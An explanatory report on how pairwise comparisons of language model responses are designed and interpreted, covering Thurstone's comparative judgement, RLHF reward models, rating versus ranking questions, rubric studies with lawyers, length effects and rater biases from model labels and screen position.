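# Comparing Language Model Answers in Pairs: Interfaces, Human Raters and AI Assistance

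## What a pairwise comparison of model answers is

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The prompt is the request someone gives a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the response is the text the model produces. The person who judges is the rater, who may be a paid worker, an expert in the subject or an ordinary user. AI companies and academic researchers collect thousands or millions of these judgements and use them to calculate each model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, and usually to rank many models. Much of what people know about the quality of chatbot answers comes from these comparisons.

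### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a rater sees the prompt "Write a two-sentence message asking my neighbour to turn the music down after eleven." Two responses appear side by side below it. The left one reads, "Hi, could you turn the music down after eleven on weeknights? I start work early and the bass comes right through the wall." The right one reads, "Please keep your music down after eleven. It is loud enough to keep me awake." The responses come from two different models, and the screen does not show which model wrote which.

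Under the responses comes the question, "Which response is better?", with buttons for left, right and tie (a judgement that neither is better). The left message is warmer and probably more likely to work on a neighbour. It also makes up a job with an early start, and it limits the request to weeknights, which the user never did. The rater clicks "left", and the software stores a record:

| Field | Value |
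|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text of the request |
| Left response | Full text, from model K |
| Right response | Full text, from model M |
| Choice | Left |
| Rater | R-23 |
| Time | 12 May 2026, 14:07 |

With the full texts, someone else can repeat the judgement or check whether winning responses tend to be longer. The record includes the side on which each response appeared so that others can check for position bias, since raters may favour a response because of where it appears. The rater's ID lets others check whether two people agree. The time matters because raters' standards change over time. The record doesn't include the rater's reason, so a reader can't tell whether R-23 forgave the invented job or overlooked it.

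Real records look much the same. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a public site where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. Each of the 33,000 conversations it released in 2023 has the names of both models, the full text, the vote, an anonymised user ID and a timestamp. A later release of 140,000 conversations (LMArena, 2025) adds the vote's place in the visitor's session and counts of length and formatting. It allows four outcomes, since visitors can also vote that both answers are bad. Neither release lists a field for voters' reasons, but *DSArena* (2026), a voting platform for data analysis, collects them.

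### Why there is no answer key

A program can check the answer to a multiple-choice question or a sum against a key, but there is no key for the message to the neighbour or for most of what people ask chatbots to write. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave this as one reason for building their site, saying that for many complex tasks a definitive correct answer is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish.

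One way round the problem is to have a person write a reference answer and count how many words the model's response shares with it. ROUGE, long the standard measure for summaries, works like this. But a third message to the neighbour ("Would you mind keeping it quieter late at night?") could be excellent and share hardly a word with either of the two above. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) noted that earlier work had found ROUGE to correlate poorly with human judgement. It also reported that the reference answers could be weak. In a widely used set of news articles, raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written reference summary. The researchers checked these cases by hand and generally agreed with the raters.

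Chiang and colleagues ask their visitors to pick the better of two answers rather than mark each one out of seven or ten. They chose this method because they saw no easy way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard.

### Thurstone's comparative judgement

Pairwise comparison is much older than chatbots. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, reported an experiment with 266 students and nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide. He arranged the offences in all 171 possible pairs and told the students to underline the more serious one in each. If two seemed equal, they had to guess. In the classical exercise, people judged which of two weights felt heavier. Thurstone recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that he found questions like the one about offences more interesting to put to a class.

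Pairwise comparisons can show how far apart two items are as well as which ranks higher, because the amount of disagreement among judges measures the distance. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone imagined that 90 per cent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, while only 55 per cent call B worse than C. A and B must then lie much further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C do.

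Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, made this exact. An item does not strike a person the same way every time. Its apparent seriousness (or excellence, or weight) fluctuates around a typical value $S$ with a spread $\sigma$. In a comparison the person has two such impressions and picks whichever is higher at that moment. When the typical values are far apart, the lower item almost never comes out on top; when they are close, it often does. So the proportion of choices gives back the distance:

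$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of judgements in favour of item 1, and $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. If $r$ is zero and all items have the same spread, taken as the unit, the formula becomes $S_1 - S_2 = 1.41\,x_{12}$. In the example, the 90 per cent gives a distance of 1.81 and the 55 per cent a distance of 0.18, about a tenth as much.

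Strictly, the law describes one person who judges the same pair repeatedly. To apply it to a group, Thurstone had to assume that opinions were normally distributed around one central value, which he thought safe as long as prejudice for or against some feature did not split the group. The scale fitted the students' judgments well. It implied that 83 per cent would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent had. However, it ranked rape as the worst offence, even though 56 per cent had called homicide worse than rape when comparing the two directly. This happened because an offence's position depends on its comparisons with all the others. Thurstone thought the discrepancy might be noise.

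He described what he had measured as seriousness "as judged", and he allowed that the group might be "quite wrong" by an objective standard. A win rate likewise measures quality as judged by whoever compared the answers.

### Are people really better at comparing?

The idea usually associated with Thurstone is that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. The best argument for it is that a harsh rater who takes two points off every response does not change their order. Raikes, Scorey and Shiell (2009), in *Grading examinations using expert judgements from a diverse pool of judges*, relied on this when they had senior examiners, other examiners, teachers and university lecturers rank biology exam scripts, three at a time. The four groups may well have differed in strictness, but the scales that the researchers built from their rankings correlated at between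 0.92 and 0.95. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) similarly argues that rating chatbot dialogues on a scale requires the rater to keep one standard throughout, while comparing two dialogues requires only the pair at hand.

Fewer studies have tested comparing against rating directly. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports such a test on how well captions fit images. The researchers converted each rater's scores into the comparisons they implied, leaving out equal scores, and found that raters agreed with each other more when they had compared directly.

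*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on language models. It analyses 1.26 million blind votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. A vote that both answers are bad is an absolute judgement, because it means that neither met the voter's standard. Within the same pair of models, the share of such votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1 per cent. Individual voters became harsher over time, and new voters started out harsher. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so voters' standards rose without changing their preferences between the two models.

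*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) raises a serious objection from educational testing, where the method is used to mark exams. It points out that advocates rarely cite anyone but Thurstone and the later psychologist Donald Laming for the claim that people compare better than they rate. Thurstone's main contribution was the scale. Laming did hold that people compare better than they rate, but he called their comparisons "little better than ordinal" and did not think people were good at either task. Thurstone also worked with things that a judge takes in almost at once, such as a handwriting sample. With two long texts, the judge has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on the inner standard that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. This risk is greater with two ten-page reports, which models now often write, than with two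 messages to a neighbour.

### From summaries to professional work

The modern practice developed in work on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, showed raters a Reddit post with two summaries and asked them to choose the better one. They trained the raters closely and kept checking their work. Raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). The researchers collected more than 64,000 comparisons.

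Two years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors judged responses to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. To produce training data, they ranked several responses at once. The result was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors preferred the responses of its largest version to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, in 85 per cent of comparisons.

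Chatbot Arena opened judging to the public in April 2023, and by January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Similar sites followed for code, scientific questions and data analysis. Experts now also compare larger pieces of work. For *UI-Bench* (2025), designers judge apps and websites built by AI tools, and for OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare work products from their own occupations. *UI-Bench* uses pairs because designers disagree about what the points on a scale mean. It also cites reliability figures of 0.95 to 0.97 from school assessment, but these come from adaptive schemes, which choose the next pair based on earlier judgments, and some research suggests that such schemes inflate the statistic.

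### Measuring models and training them

Developers use pairwise comparisons to measure models and also to train them, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two groups working independently in 2011. Both had machines learn their objective from preferences, such as which of two behaviours was better, instead of from numerical rewards.

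Human raters cannot judge every response that a model produces in training, so developers first build a stand-in. This is the reward model, which learns from human preferences to predict which response people will prefer. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues it gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first:

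$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is predicted to choose each one 50 per cent of the time. With a lead of one point, the predicted chance that the rater chooses the higher-scoring response is 73 per cent, and with a lead of two points it is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions best fit the raters' recorded choices. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its original behaviour and producing kinds of text that the reward model was not trained on.

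One dataset can serve both measurement and training, and Arena offered its 2023 release for both. The rest of this report is about measurement and discusses training only where it changes what a measurement means, as it does when a model has learned from the same kind of judgement that later grades it. For example, the trained summarization models had learned to write longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for their models over the human references fell by about five percentage points, though most of the advantage remained. Ouyang and colleagues worried that InstructGPT might have learned only the tastes of its own contractors, so they brought in raters who had produced none of the training data. These raters preferred it over GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors did. Even so, the researchers wrote that they had fitted the model to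 the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and made no claim about human values in general.

### Where AI enters the judging

A language model can also replace the human rater. It receives the prompt and both answers, and returns "left" or "right". Researchers call such a model an LLM (large language model) judge. It is fast and cheap, but the resulting win rate is based on the model's choices, so its value depends on how well those choices match people's.

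With rater assistance, a human still decides but first sees output from an AI system, such as search results or a critique. In this example, a critique might have noted that the user never mentioned an early start at work, and R-23 might then have clicked "right". The risk is over-reliance, where the rater accepts a wrong suggestion.

AI can also decide which comparisons humans see. In routing, which some papers call hybridization, an LLM judge evaluates the pairs on which its confidence is high, and people evaluate the rest. This saves human time only if the judge's confidence predicts reasonably well when it is right.

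## Choosing between rating, categorical and ranking questions

R-23's click on "left" recorded which message to the neighbour R-23 chose, but not how good either message was. A different question could have captured that. In a rating question, the rater gives one response a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. In a categorical question, the rater picks from named options, such as "yes" or "no" for "makes up a fact". In a ranking question, the rater puts responses in order, and a pairwise comparison is a ranking of two. Each kind takes a different amount of effort and leaves something out, so researchers often combine them.

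### The InstructGPT questions

Ouyang and colleagues used all three kinds for InstructGPT. The rater saw the prompt next to one response and scored its overall quality from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Below the score came yes/no questions. The researchers collected eleven of these labels, on whether the response:

- fails to follow the correct instruction or task
- is inappropriate for a customer assistant
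- hallucinates (makes up information)
- satisfies a constraint given in the instruction, such as a length limit
- contains sexual content
- contains violent content
- encourages, or fails to discourage, violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm
- denigrates a protected class
- gives harmful advice
- expresses an opinion
- expresses a moral judgement

After going through the responses one by one, the rater saw them all together and ranked them from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

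Raters need to know what counts as good before they can judge overall quality. The instructions told them to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful response should "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task", which included writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. Raters also had to watch for invented context. If a user wants a polite reply to an email, the response shouldn't say that the user is free next weekend. By that standard, the early start at work counts against the left-hand message.

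The three criteria can conflict, so the instructions for the final evaluation also covered trade-offs. For most tasks, raters were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could still choose a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not high-stakes, unlike medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were told to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues had instead told raters to put helpfulness first, so the same interface recorded a different preference at each stage, and a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which instructions raters followed.

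### Choosing a winner

The simplest comparison is a forced choice between two buttons. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had lawyers compare AI-written legal work this way. They told the lawyers to go with a slight preference even if it felt like a coin toss, because this gets the most information out of every vote. But a single vote doesn't show whether the rater was guessing or firmly convinced. If many people judge the same pair, their guesses should split about evenly, which shows that the responses are close.

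A tie button lets raters say that they can't choose, but it also lets them avoid difficult decisions. The usual method for training a reward model doesn't use ties. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to mark ties, then dropped the ties from the training data. When the aim is to measure models, ties do count, often as half a win for each side.

Some interfaces split the tie option into "both good" and "both bad". Suppose two models win 30 comparisons each and tie in the other 40. Either model may be good enough if raters thought both responses were good in those 40 cases, but a buyer should perhaps look for a third model if they thought both were bad. A single tie option doesn't distinguish between these cases. Chen and colleagues saw from the "both bad" votes on Chatbot Arena that voters' standards were rising.

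Raters can also say how strongly they prefer the winner. For Llama 2, a family of chat models from 2023, Meta's raters had to choose one of two responses and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The last option is close to a tie, but it still records which response the rater chose. OpenAI's raters had ranked several responses to each prompt, whereas Meta used pairs, mainly to collect a greater variety of prompts. The strength labels were informative. On Meta's own helpfulness data, its reward model predicted the rater's choice in 80.7 per cent of the pairs marked "significantly better", but in only 54.7 per cent of those marked "negligibly better/unsure".

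Strength labels are harder to compare between groups of raters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired raters through two firms. Verdicts from one firm's raters clustered around "better" on either side, while those from the other, which handled non-English prompts, clustered around the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that the first firm may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts. The non-English prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the responses.

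### Scoring one response

Raters score each response on its own, so average ratings can show that a model does worse on legal questions than on recipes. A win rate may not show this, because the rival model may also do worse on legal questions. Ratings also scale well, because nine responses need only nine scores.

One problem with ratings is that their meaning depends on the instructions and on how each rater interprets them. Good instructions describe each point on the scale. On the correctness scale of Wang and colleagues, 5 means completely correct with nothing necessary missing, 4 allows a small omission but nothing misleading, and 3 is for a mixture of right and wrong. In one InstructGPT task, raters judged from 1 to 7 how plausibly a text continued the sentence it was given, and under the instructions they could use a 7 "pretty liberally". Comparing an average of 6 on that scale with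 an average of 6 on a stricter one would not be very informative.

Scores also bunch near the top of the scale. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked paid workers to rate responses from Alpaca, a small model of that year, from 1 to 7. About 80 per cent of the responses scored above 4, and a large share received a 7. A stronger model would leave even less room at the top to tell a good response from an excellent one.

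### Labelling faults

Yes/no questions are the most specific of these, and can show how often a model makes a particular error, which can't be worked out from its win rate. On tasks such as summarization, where the response should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for GPT-3.

Many faults are rare, so comparing models on them takes a lot of data. Ouyang and colleagues found clear differences between models on four of their yes/no labels: following the instruction, respecting its constraints, hallucination, and suitability for a customer assistant. The other faults came up too rarely to show a statistically significant difference. A yes/no label also ignores degree, so a wrong date and an invented court case both count as one "yes".

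Raters must be able to answer the question from the text they are shown. The InstructGPT raters originally had to judge whether a response was "potentially harmful". This required too much speculation about how someone would use the text, so the researchers replaced it with narrower questions about what the text contained.

With eleven yes/no labels for each response and nine responses to a prompt, a rater could face up to 99 questions before starting on the ranking.

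### Ranking several responses

One ranking yields many pairs. Each of $K$ responses can form a pair with $K-1$ others, and this counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses per prompt to collect comparisons faster. Ranking four responses produces 6 pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. About 33,000 training prompts gave them roughly ten times that many pairs.

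These pairs carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons, because a rater who ranks A above B and B above C has also placed A above C, perhaps without comparing the two. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, and $\log_2 362{,}880$ is about 18.5, so a ranking of nine contains at most as much information as 18.5 independent two-way choices, about half of what 36 such choices would provide.

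The overlap caused a problem in training InstructGPT's reward model. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted after a single pass, learning the peculiarities of those examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They fixed this by processing all pairs from one prompt together.

A ranking also can't record circular preferences. In separate comparisons, a rater may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a useful sign that the choice was close or that different qualities decided each pair. Ranking gets harder as the texts get longer. Nine short answers are manageable, but few people could keep nine long reports in mind at once.

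### Asking for reasons

Written reasons can reveal things that the buttons weren't designed to capture, but they take time to write, and someone has to read and sort them before counting them. Bansal and colleagues included an explanation box in a small qualitative study but removed it for the main data collection. Yang and colleagues made comments optional, while Wang and colleagues required 10 to 50 words on every preference. A stated reason may still differ from the real one. For example, a rater who liked the longer response because it looked thorough may well write "more complete".

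### Scoring first, then comparing

The InstructGPT order, with single responses first and the comparison last, is still in use. In Wang and colleagues' protocol, a rater receives two responses and scores each from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness. The rater can also tick boxes for particular faults, such as missing information or an unwarranted refusal. The rater then justifies each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other response.

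Raters compare the two responses only after this, choosing from six options that range from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They cannot choose a tie, but they can say that neither response is valid, and one such vote removes the pair from the dataset. At least three people judge each pair. The researchers average the three closest verdicts, or discard the pair if even these are far apart. Some averages round to zero, so the dataset still contains ties.

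*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI search feature built for RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Annotators first score each answer by itself on minimum requirements, including factual grounding, safety and format. They then compare answers side by side and give an overall preference, which mostly reflects softer qualities such as usefulness and concision.

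This division seems sensible. An answer with dangerous medical advice should fail even if the alternative is worse, but a comparison alone would record it as the winner. Concision has no obvious pass mark, so it is easier to judge with a second answer for comparison. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea in training by multiplying a score for the minimum requirements by a score for everything else, so a false answer gains little from being well organised.

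### Setting up the questions in software

Researchers don't need to program these screens themselves. Argilla's *Questions*, a page in the documentation of an open-source annotation tool, describes a separate setting for each type. An InstructGPT-style form for three responses could include these lines:

```python
rg.RatingQuestion(name="quality_a", values=[1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7])
rg.LabelQuestion(name="invents_facts_a", labels=["yes", "no"])
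rg.RankingQuestion(name="order", values=["a", "b", "c"])
rg.TextQuestion(name="reason", required=False)
```

The first two lines would need copies for responses B and C. Rating values in Argilla must be between 0 and 10, so a preference scale from −3 to 3 works better as a label question with six named options. At least one question on the form must be compulsory.

Label Studio, another open-source tool, uses the XML tags `Rating`, `Choices` and `Ranker` for the same three types, and `Pairwise` for a plain choice between two items. Potato, a tool from academic researchers, uses a configuration file to set each question's type, such as `likert` for a scale or `radio` for named options. A `radio` question with the options "A", "B" and "tie" makes a simple comparison. Work on open-source tools can stop with little notice, so it is worth checking the date of the latest release before building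 a project on one.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

If ratings and comparisons gave the same results, researchers could collect whichever was cheaper. Bansal and colleagues tested whether they do, using 500 pairs of responses. Thirteen workers scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. Both groups had to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers averaged three workers' scores for each response and rounded the average to a whole number. The response with the higher score won its pair, and equal scores counted as a tie. The researchers then checked these verdicts against the majority of three votes from the comparison group on the same pair.

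| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Tie on scores, winner side by side | 27.5% |
| Winner on scores, tie side by side | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Two responses can get equal scores even when one is clearly better. Suppose a parent asks for an explanation of the moon's phases for a nine-year-old. Response A correctly explains that the sun always lights half the moon and that we see different amounts of the lit half as the moon goes round us. Response B gives the same explanation and adds an experiment with a ball and a lamp. Three raters score A at 4, 5 and 5, an average of 4.67. Three others score B at 5, 5 and 6, an average of 5.33. Both averages round to 5, so the responses tie. When raters see the responses side by side, the experiment is the only difference, and every rater picks B.

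The opposite verdicts are harder to explain. In one case the researchers examined, the people comparing the two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. The people scoring responses one at a time had marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the task.

The 40.6 per cent agreement between scores and comparisons is not far above the 33 per cent or so expected by chance, given how often each method produced ties and wins. However, different people answered the two questions, and people disagree even when they answer the same one. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's side-by-side votes with the majority vote of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7 per cent. With the same half credit, scores and comparisons agree on about 63 per cent of pairs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because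 the first is for an individual against a group and the second is for two groups. Still, ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the inconsistency. If the AI results are a guide, it can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 answered both questions itself and its verdicts matched only 42 per cent of the time.

The choice of question can also affect which model looks better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to a prompt. Human raters then judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When they compared responses side by side, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they scored each response separately, the gains were nearly the same, at 4.3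 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the ratings-trained one.

### Testing rubrics against comparisons

A rubric is a list of criteria, written in advance, that a rater uses to score a response by adding or subtracting points. For the message to the neighbour, a rubric might give 2 points for asking the neighbour to turn the music down after eleven, 1 for keeping to two sentences and 1 for a friendly tone, and take off 2 for a made-up job. The left message would score 2 and the right one 3, although R-23 preferred the left. If the deduction for the made-up job were only 1 point, the two would tie. Whoever writes the rubric chooses these weights before seeing the responses, whereas a rater comparing two responses has to weigh the criteria on the spot.

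Yang and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks resemble the work of large US law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause to favour the client or charting the harms described in a deposition. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for structure, style and substance, and deductions for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. Each lawyer alternated between the methods from task to task and never used both on the same task.

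Testing which method works better requires a standard of quality that doesn't depend on either. The researchers made one by prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompt set the level of six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions of each task at each level. A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice found that the resulting differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work.

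For each task the researchers then put the three levels in order, once by average rubric score and once by the lawyers' comparisons, and checked each order against the intended one with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a level's intended rank and its measured rank, and $n$ is the number of levels, which is three. The intended order scores 1, an order with two neighbouring levels swapped scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. Random orders score 0 on average.

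| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparisons had a much higher rank correlation and took less than half the time. Eight LLM judges also showed an advantage for comparisons. But the gap is much smaller for single judgements, at 12.7 percentage points. The rank correlation pools judgements from many lawyers, which turns a modest tendency into a nearly perfect order. Each pair of levels within a task had 17 comparisons on average. If these are independent and each is right 66.9 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 93 per cent of the time. For someone with only one or two lawyers to consult, the 66.9 per cent accuracy of a single comparison is the more relevant figure.

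### How much of the result is length?

A more serious problem is that the better versions were longer. An "excellent" response was typically about twice as long as an "intermediate" one, and a judge who always picked the longer text would have picked the better version 99.3 per cent of the time. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether judges preferred quality or length.

Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate them. They kept the "excellent" responses and had Claude rewrite the weaker ones to be longer than the "excellent" ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs, each a new version of a pair they had seen before. The "excellent" response won 43.7 per cent of the comparisons, down from 70.3 per cent in the original ones.

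The researchers split the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that doesn't. They assumed that the reversal changed only the sign of $L$:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About two-thirds of the advantage is associated with length, and the "excellent" text would win 57 per cent of the time against a text of equal length. The estimate of $Q$ is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.132.

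These results don't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer memo may cover more exceptions, and the longer rewrites may have been better in substance than the originals. In the original data, a larger gap in length also didn't make the longer response more likely to win. But 57 per cent is not far from the 54.2 per cent that rubrics achieved. The researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring on the lengthened texts, so it is unclear how far comparisons would beat rubrics at equal length.

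It is also unclear what the three levels measure. Lawyers with 20 or more years of experience favoured the higher level in only 55.7 per cent of comparisons, against 74.3 per cent for those with four to seven years. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so this may be chance, but it could also mean that they cared less about the thoroughness that the prompt asked for. Because the prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, the test includes few of the trade-offs that make real work hard to judge, such as a memo that is deep but imprecise. A follow-up with mixed profiles gave a similar result, but it used only an AI judge.

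The rubric scores may have differed so little because the responses covered much the same points. When the researchers compared scores criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. All the responses came from the same strong model, and if even an "intermediate" memo makes the required points, a rubric that checks for them should give it nearly the same score as a better memo. The scores would then be accurate measures of coverage, but not of overall quality. It is also possible that these rubrics were not very good and that better ones would have shown more difference. Penalties do not explain the small differences, since removing the deductions had little effect on the lawyers' results.

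### What rubrics are good for

Yang and colleagues don't recommend giving up rubrics. A rubric score can be traced to the criteria behind it, while a preference shows only which memo was judged better. If a firm learns that a model lost points for missing a filing deadline, the firm knows what to fix. An outsider can also inspect the criteria and object to one of them, which is much harder with a lawyer's overall judgement.

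Rubrics can also be reused. Experts have to write them first, which is expensive, but the same rubric then works for every later model, whereas with comparisons, raters have to compare each new model with its rivals. A rubric can also show that all the responses fall short, which matters more to a client than knowing which one is least bad.

The main weakness of rubrics is that nobody can list every criterion in advance. A persuasive argument or a good strategic decision may earn no points because the rubric doesn't cover it. Raters can also let a general impression influence their scores on individual criteria, which psychologists call a halo effect. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide people as they compare, or deriving criteria from comparisons that experts have already made. Wang and colleagues already do something close to the first, since their raters work through scores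 and fault boxes before stating a preference.

### Which question for which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which model people prefer | Pairwise comparison with a tie or strength option | Doesn't show whether either response is good |
| Collect many preferences for training | Forced choice, or a ranking of several responses | Guesses look like convictions; pairs from one ranking overlap |
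| Check whether responses are good enough | Rating with a description of each point | Raters differ in strictness, and scores bunch near the top |
| Count particular faults | Yes/no label | Rare faults need large samples |
| Audit a score or diagnose a model | Rubric | Misses what its author didn't foresee |
| Learn why raters chose as they did | Written reason | Slow to write and to analyse |

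## Laying out the comparison screen

The design of the comparison screen can change which response raters choose. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that AI researchers tend to treat the interface as an implementation detail, even though it affects the quality of the feedback they collect. The main rule is to display both responses the same way, so that raters judge only their content.

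### Hiding who wrote the response

If R-23 had known that a favourite model wrote the left-hand message, R-23 might have chosen it for that reason. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) measured how much labelling a text's source can affect such choices. They paid online workers to compare a text by a person with a text by an AI model. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), and some saw the labels swapped. The table gives the share of choices for the text that a person actually wrote.

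| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing an encyclopedia introduction | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising a news article | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

The texts were the same in every column, so the labels caused the difference of 15 to 22 percentage points. Without labels, workers misidentified the author 43 to 50 per cent of the time, so they could tell little about the author from the text alone.

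The labels "human" and "AI" contrast more starkly than two model names do, so the effect of model names may well be smaller. Researchers can measure it by showing the same pairs with names to some raters and without names to others. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, tests the effect of a label in much this way. Hiding the name field isn't always enough, because some responses begin with "I'm Claude" or something similar. It helps to search the responses for model and company names before raters see them.

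### Randomising left and right

Suppose raters click "left" in a share $b$ of comparisons regardless of what is there, and judge the content in the rest, where model K wins a share $p$. K's expected win rate depends on where it appears:

$$W_{\text{left}} = (1-b)p + b \qquad W_{\text{right}} = (1-b)p \qquad W_{\text{random}} = (1-b)p + \tfrac{b}{2}$$

If $p$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.1, K wins 64 per cent of comparisons when it is always on the left and 54 per cent when it is always on the right. If the software picks the side at random for each comparison, K wins 59 per cent. Randomising stops the layout from favouring either model, although the careless clicks still pull K's win rate slightly towards 50 per cent.

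It also makes position bias easier to detect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. The researchers couldn't say why. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may have favoured whatever they read last. The second response had a similar lead in the separate scores raters gave before comparing the two, but this doesn't settle the question, because they may have read it second then too.

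When sides are assigned at random, stronger models appear on the left and right equally often, so if raters consistently choose one side more than half the time, that suggests position bias. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that, in a dataset with random positions, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while LLM judges favoured it.

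Another test is to show a pair again with the sides swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in many languages, did this for 10 per cent of its pairs, and raters were over 90 per cent consistent. In a smaller test in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), raters chose the same side both times in up to 20 per cent of cases. Such repeated choices suggest position bias if one side gets many more of them than the other. They can also come from random clicking, which would produce left both times in 25 per cent of pairs and right both times in another 25 per cent.

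### Hiding votes and other metadata

Raters may also be swayed by what they are told other people prefer. Koo and colleagues added a made-up statistic to some comparisons, such as "85% believe that System Star is better". Raters followed it in 47 per cent of cases, while random choices would have scored about 25 per cent under the researchers' counting method. An irrelevant remark that one system liked to eat oranges and apples also seemed to have some effect, at 35 per cent. Agreement between the raters was modest, so these figures are rough.

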